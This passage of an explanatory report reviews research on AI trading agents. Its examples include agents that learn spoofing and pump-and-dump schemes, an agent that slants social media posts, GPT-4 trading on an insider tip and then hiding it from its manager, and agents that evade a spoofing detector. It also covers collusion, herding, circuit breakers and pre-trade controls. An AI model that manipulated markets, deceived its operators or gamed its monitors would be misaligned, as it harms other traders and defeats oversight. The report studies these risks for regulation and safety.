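Researchers have studied learned manipulation for over a decade. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) used reinforcement learning to model what encourages traders to spoof. Later experiments tested whether a system would learn to manipulate without its designer suggesting it.

*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) describes an artificial market with 900 simple traders, whose orders depended on the share's fundamental value, its recent price trend and chance. A genetic algorithm ran 15 million simulations to search for the most profitable sequence of 800 actions, each of which was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing.

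The winning sequence was a pump and dump, a scheme to drive up a price and sell at the top. The algorithm bought heavily at the start, which raised the price. The other traders followed the trend, so the price kept rising after the heavy buying stopped, and the algorithm sold its shares at the higher prices.

Mizuta then repeated the search with fixed prices, as in an ordinary backtest. The algorithm mostly bought while the price was below the fundamental value, which is a legitimate strategy. A system cannot learn to move prices from data in which its orders don't affect them. The risk is therefore higher for systems that train in a simulator whose traders react to their orders, or that keep learning while they trade.

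The experiment shows that such a search can find manipulation, but not how often. Mizuta ran the whole search once, in a market where the other traders started from the same random numbers every time. Those traders also gave the recent trend, on average, 100 times as much weight as the fundamental value, so almost any price rise would have attracted more buying.

Data from a real exchange suggest that false orders could pay there too. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, measure how far the order book tilts towards buyers:

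imbalance = (shares wanted − shares offered) ÷ (shares wanted + shares offered)

The formula counts only orders at the best available prices. If those include buy orders for 900 shares and sell orders for 300, the imbalance is 0.5. In April 2023, traders on Nasdaq bought about 33 Apple shares a second at the offered price when the imbalance was above 1/3, and about 9 a second when it was below −1/3. A seller who raises the imbalance might therefore find a buyer sooner.

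Cartea and colleagues used such data in a model of a market maker that delegates its trading to a learning algorithm. The algorithm's reward is profit minus a penalty for holding a large inventory, and none of its permitted actions is labelled as spoofing. For every share they examined, the best strategy over some range of inventory penalties included placing a large order on one side of the book and then trading on the other. The lower the penalty, the more often the strategy spoofed, because accidental fills mattered less. The penalty, which an operator might set according to appetite for risk, can therefore also determine whether the best strategy includes spoofing.

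This result is a calculation, and a real algorithm might not find the best strategy. The basic model also assumes that a false order tilts the order book and that traders respond to the tilt as they would to a real imbalance. In an extension of the model, the result still holds when false orders sometimes fail, as long as they have a meaningful chance of working.

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studies a market where an order's lasting effect on the price grows with the order's size to the power of 0.1. If buying one share raises the price by one step, buying 20 shares one at a time raises it by 20 steps, but selling all 20 at once lowers it by only 20^0.1, or about 1.35, steps. A trader can therefore profit by buying gradually and selling everything at once, provided the immediate cost of trading is low enough.

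After 500 training episodes, the system made a small but statistically significant profit at the two lower levels of volatility. At the highest level, which was estimated from Microsoft's share price and was 5.6 times the middle one, its profit was indistinguishable from chance. The profits of two strategies calculated with full knowledge of how the market worked were also indistinguishable from chance at that level.

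There is also reason to doubt that the system discovered this scheme. The paper's reward formula counts the value of a purchase as a gain rather than a cost. The system learned to buy for 20 steps and sell at the last one, when the rules required it to end with no shares. When the researchers reversed the sign in the formula, the system sold first. It may therefore have bought because the formula rewarded buying, without learning that its purchases would raise the later sale price.

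### Training a system not to spoof

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested whether a trading system would learn to spoof and whether training could prevent it. The simulated market contained 500 traders who placed partly random orders, 500 who traded on their own estimates of the share's value, and 10 high-frequency traders who predicted prices from the order book. A learning agent's reward was its profit minus a small charge for each request it sent to the exchange.

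One version of the agent could only buy at the current price, sell or wait. Another could also place buy orders slightly below the current price and cancel them. Nobody told it to combine these actions, but it learned to spoof and earned far more than the first, mostly at the expense of the high-frequency traders.

To train this behaviour away, Byrd first wrote a program that spoofed on purpose and used its orders to train a detector. The detector reads an agent's last 20 actions and returns a score between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning almost certain spoofing. He then used this score in two ways:

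- Reward shaping multiplies the reward for a profitable sale by one minus the score. With a score of 0.9, a profit of $100 counts as $10.
- Action reranking scores the history that each possible next action would create, and lowers the chance of actions that would make it look like spoofing.

These are averages per simulated day. The last column leaves out the fastest of the high-frequency traders:

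| Agent | Profit | Detector score | Result of each high-frequency trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rules written by hand | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
| Learning, cannot cancel orders | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Learning, unrestricted | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Learning, with reward shaping | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| Learning, with action reranking | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the last two agents earned high profits without learning to spoof, but the other columns give reason for doubt. These agents still earned about 50 times as much as the one that could not cancel orders, and the high-frequency traders still lost almost 50 times as much. Some of this could be legitimate profit from more flexible orders, but the agents may also have spoofed occasionally or misled other traders in a way the detector did not recognise.

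The detector score can't settle the question, because the agents were trained to lower it. The detector was also trained on variants of a single hand-written strategy, and it ignored the price and size of orders. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only behaviour the detector recognises. An independent test would need a second detector not used in training.

Preventing the agent from cancelling orders is the more convincing safeguard, since the agent then cannot place false orders and withdraw them. This restriction lowered its profit, although much of the extra profit in the other versions may have come from conduct that the operator would not want.

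Every action in the experiment was legal on its own, so checking orders one at a time would have found nothing wrong. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) extends this problem to groups of language-model agents, where oversight has to connect their messages, their requests and the state of the market over time.

### Manipulation through social media posts

A detector that checks only orders would miss an agent that misleads people through what it writes. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025), a reinforcement-learning agent chose how many shares to trade and produced a number between −1 and 1. Software converted this number into a tone, such as "extremely negative", and a small language model wrote a social media post about the share in that tone. A second trader read the posts and bought or sold according to their tone.

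The agent was rewarded when its portfolio gained value and had no information about what the second number did. The simulation replayed Nasdaq orders for nine securities on five days. When the second trader could see the posts, the agent's average profit rose from $533 to $803 a day. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to slant its posts so that the other trader would move prices in its favour.

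The evidence for this is weak. Profits varied so much that, if the trials were independent, the increase was only about 1.4 standard errors above zero. The two experiments used the same days, so a day-by-day comparison might be more conclusive. The second trader's average loss grew by only about $2.50 a day, so nearly all of the agent's extra $270 must have come from the replayed orders, which could not react to the posts. Byrd also measured these profits on the same hour of data that the agent had trained on. The experiment shows a plausible route to manipulation, but doesn't show that it would work in a real market.

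### Trading on an insider tip

Language models can also break rules without any training in a market, because the goal and the pressure can come from the prompt. In the best-known example, a 2023 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 acted as an investment manager in a simulated company, where it was put under pressure to perform and given an insider tip. The model traded on the tip and then hid this from its fictional manager, although the prompt had not told it to lie. How often it made the trade depended strongly on whether its instructions stressed profit or discouraged such behaviour.

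GPT-4 is now several generations old. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) returned to the stock-trading scenario with two families of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He argues that the original experiment showed deceptive behaviour but not a deceptive mechanism. He imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. The program would trade and deny it a quarter of the time, but it wouldn't choose the lie in order to mislead anyone.

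Shkolnikov therefore proposes looking at how strongly a model favours each answer before it randomly picks its words. A model that favours denial only when it has a gain to protect gives better evidence of deception than one that often answers wrongly. In some of his tests, deceptive-looking behaviour arose without a deceptive mechanism, but in others, what the recipient knew affected whether the model favoured a false answer.

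An illegal trade followed by a false report is a serious problem for an operator whichever mechanism produced it, but the remedy depends on the mechanism. If a model gives the truth a higher probability and random word choice occasionally produces a lie, a lower temperature should make lies rarer. The same change would make a model lie more consistently if it gives the lie a higher probability.

Shkolnikov is an independent researcher, and his paper is a preprint. His tests do not show how often the leading commercial models would trade on a tip today. An operator would have to test the model it plans to use, with prompts that include realistic pressure to earn money.

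### How retraining can weaken a safeguard

A system that passes such a test may behave differently after further training. The AFM warns that harmful behaviour may persist even when the objective includes rules on market integrity, and that later training can weaken those protections.

The penalty from the first example shows one way this could happen. A $40 penalty is enough to deter spoofing while spoofing gains $30. Suppose fewer people now trade the share, so the same false orders raise its price by $0.10. Spoofing then gains 100 − 20 = $80, so it increases the reward by $40 even after the penalty. If the operator retrains the system on recent data, it can learn to spoof even though nobody changed the reward function or the penalty.

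According to the AFM, training a language model further on a narrow task can make it misbehave outside that task, which is known as emergent misalignment, and the effect appears stronger in more capable models.

The AFM wants firms to show that their safeguards still work after deployment and retraining, and to keep records of both. It also advises regulators to watch how systems behave in live markets instead of relying on built-in constraints. The AFM calls its study exploratory and bases its warning about self-learning systems on academic research, so the study does not show how common the problem is at trading firms. The AFM also warns that self-learning systems could tacitly collude, settling on less competitive prices without any agreement.

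### Intent and effect in the law

There appears to be no public enforcement case over manipulation that a trading system learned without its operator's intent. Spoofing cases in general are common. Byrd notes that the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), filed and resolved 16 in 2020, including a record $920 million settlement. That settlement, with JPMorgan, concerned orders placed by human traders.

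The lack of cases is only weak evidence that learned manipulation does not happen. A regulator that finds false orders sees the same pattern whether a person planned them or a system learned to place them, and a firm can settle without explaining how its strategy developed.

The difference matters more in the United States than in the European Union. The US Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures and other derivatives, defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Under CFTC guidance, reckless trading does not count as spoofing. For shares, US authorities rely on broader bans on manipulation and fraud, which generally also require a culpable state of mind.

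In the 1,000-share example, the operator wanted a good price and may never have thought about cancelled orders. Prosecutors often infer a trader's intent from a pattern of orders, but the pattern here shows only what the system learned to do. They would still have to attribute intent to a person or firm.

Some learned strategies might not fit the US definition of spoofing even if the law treated a system's objective as its intent. In the model by Cartea and colleagues, the market maker sometimes benefits when its large order is filled, because the lopsided order book helps it exit the new position quickly. The order misleads other traders, but the strategy doesn't depend on cancelling it before execution.

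The EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation mainly by its effects. Under Article 12, orders can count as manipulation if they give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A regulator does not have to prove intent, although a firm can defend itself by showing that it had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice. The false buy orders in the example would probably count as manipulation. EU law requires criminal punishment only for serious, intentional cases.

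### Whether existing law is enough

Those who think existing law suffices can point out that some person or firm deploys every system. The AFM holds that market participants remain fully accountable for the results, however complex the technology. The effects test in Article 12 already covers learned spoofing. In the United States, a separate CFTC rule against manipulation and fraud covers reckless as well as intentional conduct. An operator that keeps a system running after repeated warnings about its orders would also find it hard to claim it did not know what the system was doing.

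The opposing argument starts with an operator that had no such warning. Mizuta cites the legal scholar Gregory Scopino, who argued that under US rules, a person who builds a trading system without intending manipulation may not be responsible if the system manipulates the market. If so, nobody would be responsible, although other traders would lose as much as they would to a deliberate scheme. A strict intent requirement could also reward operators for not examining their systems' orders, because intent is harder to prove when an operator knows less.

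Mizuta proposes requiring builders to prevent their systems from manipulating markets. Byrd suggests that regulators recommend or require several detectors of harmful behaviour. Either proposal would let a regulator ask whether the operator took adequate precautions, without establishing what the operator intended. A rule that only requires detectors could fall short, because the experiment with the detector shows that an agent can avoid triggering one while other traders keep losing money to the agent.

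Even under the effects test, a regulator has to notice the pattern, and misleading signals may come from outside the order book. The AFM considers that Article 12, which also covers "any other behaviour" that misleads the market, may need to be reinterpreted to apply to people who plant false data for trading systems to read.

For learned spoofing, the legal gap is mostly in the US spoofing offence, and it is widest the first time a system spoofs. Even then, ignorance is becoming a weaker excuse, because published experiments show that an agent rewarded for profit and free to place and cancel orders can learn to spoof. An operator that deploys such an agent without testing for spoofing may be reckless. The spoofing offence would not cover recklessness, but the broader CFTC rule could.

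## When many such systems trade in one market

An operator can test its own system for losses and manipulation, but the outcome also depends on the other systems in the market. Systems that learn from their profits may come to trade less aggressively against each other than competitors normally would. Economists call this tacit collusion because it arises without agreement or communication. Such collusion keeps prices from fully reflecting what the traders know. Systems that share a model, data or instructions can cause the opposite problem by making the same trade at the same time and pushing prices too far.

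### Why trading less can earn more

Suppose two traders both know that a share priced at $100 will be worth $103 tomorrow. Each share they buy raises the price by one cent, and both pay the final price for all their shares. If each buys 100 shares, the price rises to $102 and each earns 100 × $1 = $100. If each buys only 75, the price rises to $101.50 and each earns 75 × $1.50 = $112.50.

| A trader's order | Profit if the other buys 75 | Profit if the other buys 100 |
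|---|---|---|
| 75 shares | $112.50 | $93.75 |
| 100 shares | $125.00 | $100.00 |

If the traders meet only once, each earns more by buying 100 shares, whatever the other does. If they meet every day, each can keep buying 75 as long as the other seems to do the same, and otherwise go back to 100. A trader who breaks this pattern earns an extra $12.50 that day, but $12.50 less on every later day that both buy 100.

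Neither trader sees the other's order, but each can infer it from the price. If the price is $101.50, both held back, and if it is $101.75, one of them did not. This only works in a quiet market. If other people's orders randomly move the price by 50 cents a day, a 25-cent difference is weak evidence of what the other trader did.

### A market of learning traders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether learning programs would arrive at such restraint on their own. Their simulated market has four kinds of participants:

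- Speculators, two in the main set-up, know what the asset will be worth at the end of the period.
- Noise traders buy and sell at random.
- Some investors ignore news and buy more whenever the price is below the asset's long-run average value.
- A market maker sets the price so as to limit both its own inventory and its pricing errors.

Each period brings a new asset that expires when the period ends, much like an option on its last day. The speculators are Q-learning programs, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with an estimated value for every order size in every situation. A situation consists of the previous price, the previous asset's true value and the current asset's true value. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

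new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate α was 0.01, and ρ, the weight on future profits, was 0.95. Suppose the old estimate is 1,000, the trade earns 60, and the best estimate in the next situation is also 1,000. The trade then implies a value of 60 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 1,010, and the estimate moves 1% of the way there, to 1,000.1. A program first tries order sizes at random and gradually shifts to those with the highest estimates. It receives no information about who else is trading.

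Dou and colleagues measure collusion on a scale from 0, the profit of ordinary competitors, to 1, the profit of a perfect cartel. With little noise in the market, the speculators averaged about 0.75, and their profits were about 10% above the competitive level. The increase is small because even a perfect cartel of two traders in such a market would earn only 12.5% more than competitors ($112.50 rather than $100 in the example).

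The effect on prices can be larger than the effect on profits. In the example, each trader buys 87.5 shares when the score is 0.75. The price then stops at $101.75 instead of $102, so its distance from the true value grows by a quarter, from $1 to $1.25. In the simulations, too, when the speculators colluded more, prices were less accurate and less informative, and the market was less liquid.

When there was little noise, each speculator earned about 54 units per period, and the investors who ignored news lost the combined 108. They would have lost roughly 98 if the speculators had competed, so collusion cost them about 10 units per period.

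### Price triggers and a shared learning bias

Dou and colleagues found that the programs reached collusion in two different ways, depending on the market. In a quiet market with many investors who ignore news, the programs learned a strategy based on price triggers, much like the two traders who watch for a price of $101.75. The learning took several steps:

1. At first, all programs trade at random. Large orders earn the most against such rivals, so their estimates rise.
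2. As random trades become rarer, all programs place large orders at once. The price moves close to the true value, profits shrink, and the estimates for large orders fall.
3. In situations where the previous price moved only moderately, these estimates eventually drop below those for small orders. The programs then switch to small orders in those situations.
4. Small orders from every program produce another moderate price move, so the same situation returns. Profits are high, and the estimates for small orders rise further.
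5. After a strong price move, large orders still have the highest estimates, so the programs return to them for a short time. This punishes whoever caused the move, although nothing in the programs represents a rival or a punishment.

To check this explanation, Dou and colleagues added unexpected orders to the trained market. The programs did not react to orders equal to 0.25% of a speculator's average order. After orders of between 2.5% and 15%, they traded more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts regardless of the order's size. When the programs no longer received the previous price, their extra profit disappeared. This is strong evidence that they relied on the price to sustain collusion.

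In a noisy market, the programs can't infer enough about each other's orders from the price for this to work. They still kept their orders small because they shared a learning bias. Suppose a large order is truly worth 100 and a small one 95. After bad luck, a program may estimate the large order at 80. It then switches to small orders and rarely collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. After good luck, it may estimate the large order at 120, but it then keeps placing large orders and the estimate drifts back to 100. Only the underestimate persists. Noise affects large orders more, so the programs reject them too often. Because all the programs make this mistake, they all profit from it.

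The same bias appeared when few investors ignored the news. The market maker then concentrates on working out the asset's value from the orders, and the speculators have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing it. Even a few random orders then dominate the price.

| | Price triggers | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Where it arose | Little noise, many investors who ignore news | Much noise, or few such investors |
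| Response when one speculator trades more aggressively | Both trade aggressively in the next period | None |
| Effect of more noise | Less collusion | More collusion |
| Effect of more weight on future profits | More collusion | Almost none |
| Effect of many more speculators | Less collusion | Less collusion |

The difference matters for regulation because, as Dou and colleagues point out, limiting the memory or complexity of trading programs might prevent price triggers but make the learning bias worse.

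### Whether real systems would collude

The most obvious objection is the training time. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. During US trading hours, that would take from about 3.5 to 8,500 years at one decision per second, or from less than a day to about 8.5 years at a thousand decisions per second. The test for settling was strict, since every program's strategy had to stay the same for a million periods in a row.

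Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulated markets before using them, and that a thousand simulations took at most six hours on the researchers' computers. This answers the objection about time, but the programs in their experiment trained together, whereas competing firms would train theirs separately, against simulated rivals. Price triggers work only if the other side holds back and retaliates at similar price levels, and strategies learned in different simulators may not match. The learning bias does not need such a match, because each program could acquire it alone.

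Q-learning is also much simpler than the systems a large trading firm might use, but more capable systems would not necessarily collude less. When Dou and colleagues gave their programs a longer history of prices and orders, collusion through price triggers grew stronger. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, cites studies that found collusion among more advanced reinforcement learners and among language models that set prices.

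The objection is stronger against the learning bias. When Dou and colleagues made one speculator trade more aggressively in the noisy market, it earned more and its rival did not respond. A firm that noticed this could keep the extra profit by trading aggressively every time, and competition would return as others copied it. Dou and colleagues consider the bias a general feature of reinforcement learning, but their main experiments demonstrate it only for Q-learning.

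The simulated market is also unusually stable. The asset's value and the random orders always follow the same probability distributions, with no crises, new competitors or rule changes. The market maker does adapt, re-estimating its pricing rule from the last 10,000 periods, and the results hold even when it is itself a learning program. But this does not show that collusion would survive a change that made the trading programs' old estimates wrong.

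Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement and wrongdoing, while the paper by Dou and colleagues rules out any agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results: the traders earn more than they would if they competed, and each could gain in the short term at the others' expense by trading more aggressively. They concede that the learning bias may not count as collusion under an earlier definition. Investors trade at worse prices whatever the name, but the name matters legally because antitrust enforcers generally look for communication or shared intent.

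The study shows that learning programs can collude in a market with the basic features of a financial one. Dou and colleagues call it a proof of concept, and in July 2025 they listed it as under revision for the *American Economic Review*. It does not show that any real trading systems collude, and its results suggest that a market with many independent speculators is less at risk than one with two or three.

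### Making the same trade at once

Agents can trade in correlated ways without long training. If a thousand agents use the same language model and receive the same headline with similar prompts, many of them may place the same order within minutes. Together these orders can move the price, even though each would hardly move it alone. If the price rises, agents that follow trends may then buy too. Firms that develop strategies separately can also end up with similar ones, because they search the same market history and language models often return to a few familiar ideas.

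Quantitative funds experienced this long before language models existed. In the second week of August 2007, many funds that chose shares by formula suffered sudden, heavy losses, although the S&P 500 ended the week slightly higher. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, proposed that at least one large fund had sold its holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases to close short positions raised the prices of shares those funds had also shorted. These losses led other funds to reduce their positions, which moved prices further in the same direction.

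Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of this type. It lost almost 7% in three days and regained about 6% on the fourth. Funds with high leverage lost several times as much, and those that had already sold missed the recovery. Khandani and Lo inferred the cause from prices, without seeing the funds' trades, but the quick rebound fits their explanation because bad news about the companies would probably have had a more lasting effect.

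### Crowding in a fleet of agents

The memecoin agents of DX Terminal Pro are a more recent example. All of them used the same Qwen model and acted about every five minutes. According to Barton and colleagues, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought a token called FEET within one hour on 1 March 2026. At the peak, they made 441 purchases in a minute. Of the 908 accounts that bought on launch day, 82 still held the token when DXRG measured the results, and 89% of those had a loss.

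The shared model probably contributed to the crowding, but users wrote their own instructions, and some may have asked for the new token. The record has no comparison group of human traders or of agents using different models. People who buy memecoins are known for rushing into the same token even without software.

Portfolios also became more alike over the three weeks. Barton and colleagues measure the overlap between two accounts by dividing the number of tokens both hold by the number that either holds. If one account holds tokens A, B and C and another holds B, C and D, the overlap is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The average overlap between pairs of accounts rose from 0.304 to 0.473.

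Part of this rise may have come from the contest's rules, which periodically eliminated the weakest of the 12 tokens. With fewer tokens left, portfolios overlap more by chance. If two accounts each picked five tokens at random, their average overlap would be 0.28 with 12 tokens and 0.47 with 8. The rise therefore does not establish that the agents' judgement converged.

Two other statistics from the fleet are weak evidence, one for crowding and one against it. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 sell cascades, which they define as at least 10 accounts selling within 10 minutes. But the fleet made about 100 trades in an average 10-minute period, so 10 sales were not unusual. They also found that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods with both buying and selling. The agents were therefore rarely unanimous, but a period with 50 purchases and a single sale would still count as two-sided.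 The hour in which 45% of the accounts bought one token is much better evidence of crowding.

### When learning systems run for the exit

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, May 2026) compares how two kinds of AI investors behave when they have reason to fear each other's withdrawals. The paper simulates a fund rather than a trading market, and investors choose whether to redeem their shares early or stay invested. Early redemptions leave less for those who stay, so the more investors leave, the more reason the others have to follow.

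In theory, everyone should leave if the fund's investments are weak enough and stay if they are strong enough. Between these extremes, either outcome can sustain itself, because each investor does best by doing what they expect the others to do.

Without a risk of default, Q-learning investors behaved as the theory predicts at both extremes and switched sharply from redeeming to staying at one point in between. If the fund could default, they all redeemed even when its investments were strong. The cause resembles the learning bias in the noisy trading market. Suppose staying pays $2 in eight cases out of ten and nothing otherwise, while redeeming always pays $1. Staying pays $1.60 on average, but a program that experiences several defaults early may estimate its value at less than $1, redeem from then on, and rarely discover the mistake.

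The bias raised the speculators' profits in the trading market because they all held back, but it made all the investors in the fund worse off. The same learning method can produce quiet collusion in one setting and a run in another, so its behaviour in one market is a poor guide to its behaviour in the other.

Language-model investors never redeemed when the investments were strong. They based their decisions on the expected payoff rather than on their own past losses, so the risk of default did not lead them to redeem. When the investments were of middling strength, identical models with identical prompts made different predictions about what the others would do, and only some redeemed. Giving each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund made their decisions more consistent, as the theory predicts.

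Copies of a model do not automatically make the same trade. In the bitcoin experiment, repeated runs of one model disagreed widely. The fund experiment suggests that copies agree when the evidence clearly favours one choice and make different choices when it doesn't. If that holds for trading, crowding would be most likely after unambiguous news, when human traders also tend to act together.

### Evidence that AI traders can herd less

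Language models may be less inclined than people to follow a crowd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee had language models repeat a laboratory experiment previously run with people. Each participant received a private hint about an asset's value, saw what others had done, and decided whether to trade. The models relied more on their own information and less on the trend than people had. They could be led to herd when the prompt told them to maximise profit and following others was the profitable choice.

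This result concerns only herding, which here means setting aside one's own information to copy others. Agents that all rely on their own information will still trade alike if that information comes from the same news feed and they interpret it with the same model. Participants in the laboratory each received a separate hint, which removed this source of correlation.

Varied instructions can help. Alejandro Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) describes a simulated stock market in which prompts assigned language models roles such as value investor, momentum trader or market maker. The models followed these roles, which often put them on opposite sides of a trade. The simulated prices still developed bubbles, and Lopez-Lira warns that similar prompts could produce correlated behaviour. If a broker gave all its customers the same default prompt, their systems would lose much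 of the variety that made his agents trade with each other.

### Why limits at each firm are not enough

A firm's limits protect it from its own positions, but the danger in a crowded market comes from the firms' combined positions. Suppose 30 funds each own 500,000 shares of a company, and 5 million of its shares change hands on a normal day. Each fund complies with its own risk rules, which cap its position at 10% of daily volume so that it can sell everything within a day. Together, however, the funds own 15 million shares, which is three days of normal trading volume.

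Each fund also has to sell if the price falls 5%. If one of them sells for an unrelated reason and the price drops that far, the other 29 have to sell a combined 14.5 million shares at once. This rush happens because every fund follows its rules. Each fund's estimate that it could sell its position within a day was correct only if the others weren't selling too.

Tighter limits at every firm would reduce the total, but none of the 30 funds could tell how crowded the trade is, because they keep their positions secret. A supervisor with data from all of them could, but it would also need to know which systems are likely to react alike. Two funds with different holdings today may buy the same share tomorrow if they run on the same model.

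In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, similarly said that the question broadens from whether firms can use models well to whether the financial system can observe and contain the resulting behaviour. She noted that trading firms for now mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly.

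The Bank of England is trying to find out which designs are prone to herding before those designs become common. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach and said it was running simulations. By June, it was working with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to test ways of simulating groups of agents.

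### Stopping the whole market

Stock exchanges can already halt trading for everyone. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%. The first two thresholds do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the session. These circuit breakers stopped the market on four days in March 2020.

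A halt gives people time to check whether a fall reflects real news and to find buyers. Anand and colleagues also suggest using circuit breakers to curb excessive selling by AI investors. But a rule based on an index can miss a crowded trade. The US rule would not have stopped trading in August 2007, because the funds lost money on how shares moved relative to one another, and the index never came near the 7% daily fall that triggers a halt. The rule would not address tacit collusion either, because collusion doesn't cause a crash.

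In her speech, Breeden asked whether markets need a way to "limit or stop trading market-wide" when malfunctioning AI models set off a crash. She compared this to a circuit breaker or a kill switch. Unlike a single firm's kill switch, it would act on many firms at once. She raised the idea as a question for research and did not propose a design. She also asked whether markets are resilient enough and whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals.

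One open question is what would trigger such a switch. Existing circuit breakers react to the size of a fall, whatever its cause. A switch for faulty AI would need evidence of the cause, and authorities might have only minutes to find it. Weeks after the market events of August 2007, researchers were still trying to explain them.

It is also unclear whose trading should stop. Stopping everyone would be simple but would penalise traders who had nothing to do with the problem. Stopping only AI systems would require exchanges to know which orders come from them, including those that retail customers' own agents send through a broker. It could also make a fall in prices worse if AI systems were doing much of the buying as well as the selling, because the remaining sellers would have fewer buyers.

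Traders also need to be able to reduce their risk. A fund that has bought shares and bet against an index to offset their risk could be left with only half of that position if only one of the two markets closes. Many assets trade in several countries, and cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on exchanges that no single authority controls. A switch in London could push the selling elsewhere unless other authorities acted at the same time.

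Learning systems could also adapt to the switch. If being unable to sell during a halt is costly, a system trained on past halts may learn to sell before the threshold is reached. If many systems did this, their selling would push the price toward the threshold. A simulation would miss this effect if it tested only how agents behave after trading stops. It also needs to cover the minutes before a halt, with agents that have already learned the rule.

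## Limits enforced outside the strategy

A trading firm's own software can check every order before it reaches the exchange and reject those that break a limit, so the firm does not have to wait for the exchange to halt the market. These pre-trade controls don't depend on the reasons for a trade, so they work the same way for an execution algorithm and for a system that develops its own strategies. They are good at stopping a single enormous order, but a bad strategy can still lose money through orders that all look normal.

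### One order on its way to the market

Suppose a system manages $5 million and owns 8,000 shares of a company. It also has an unfilled order to buy 3,000 more. The cheapest shares on offer cost $50, and the system now sends an order to buy another 4,000 at up to $50.40. The firm's software might run these checks:

| Check | Limit | This order |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | 3% above the cheapest offer, or $51.50 | $50.40 |
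| Order volume | 5,000 shares | 4,000 shares |
| Order value | $250,000 | 4,000 × $50.40 = $201,600 |
| Position, including unfilled orders | 15,000 shares | 8,000 + 3,000 + 4,000 = 15,000 shares |
| Exposure across all shares | $5 million | $4.3 million after this order |
| Message rate | 50 orders and cancellations a second | 12th message this second |
| Loss limit | $50,000 a day | $18,000 lost so far today |

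The order passes, but it uses up the position limit, so the software would reject the next purchase. A check that ignored unfilled orders would count only 12,000 shares. The system could then send ten such orders before the first one was filled, and all ten would pass.

Alongside these checks, a kill switch cancels the system's open orders and stops it from sending new ones. A person can trigger it, or the firm can set it to trigger automatically when the system reaches its loss limit.

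### What US and EU rules require

The main US rule is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Their controls must be "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital threshold, and orders that look like errors because of their price, size or repetition.

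The rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access*, puts these controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer's trading agent has to pass the broker's checks even if the customer sets no limits. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The rule lets the broker choose the numerical limits and does not mention a kill switch. A credit threshold mainly protects the broker, and a customer can lose everything in the account without exceeding it.

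*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, covers investment firms that use algorithmic trading. Before deploying an algorithm, a firm must set limits on the number of assets and trading venues, the price, value and number of orders, and the size of the strategy's positions. The firm must also be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately, on every venue. The European Commission notes that this works only if the firm always knows which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order.

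RTS 6 also requires firms to have their algorithms monitored in real time by both the trader in charge and a risk function that does not report to that trader.

The European Securities and Markets Authority's (ESMA) non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how ESMA expects firms to apply these rules. It lists five mandatory pre-trade controls: price collars, maximum order values, maximum order volumes, message limits, and a throttle on how often a strategy can repeat automatically. When an algorithm splits a large order into smaller ones, firms should check the total as well as each smaller order.

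ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which stop an order, from soft blocks, which warn a trader who can then proceed. Hard blocks are mandatory. Traders may not override them, even with someone else's consent, or get around them by splitting an order. Changing the limit requires a review that involves the risk and compliance functions. ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks with lower thresholds, and says that overriding one should take some effort, such as re-entering the order.

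The briefing tells firms to set limits with the full range of trading signals in mind, including those from reinforcement learning and generative AI, but gives no method for doing so. The operator of a system that develops its own strategies may not know that range in advance.

### Knight Capital's missing checks

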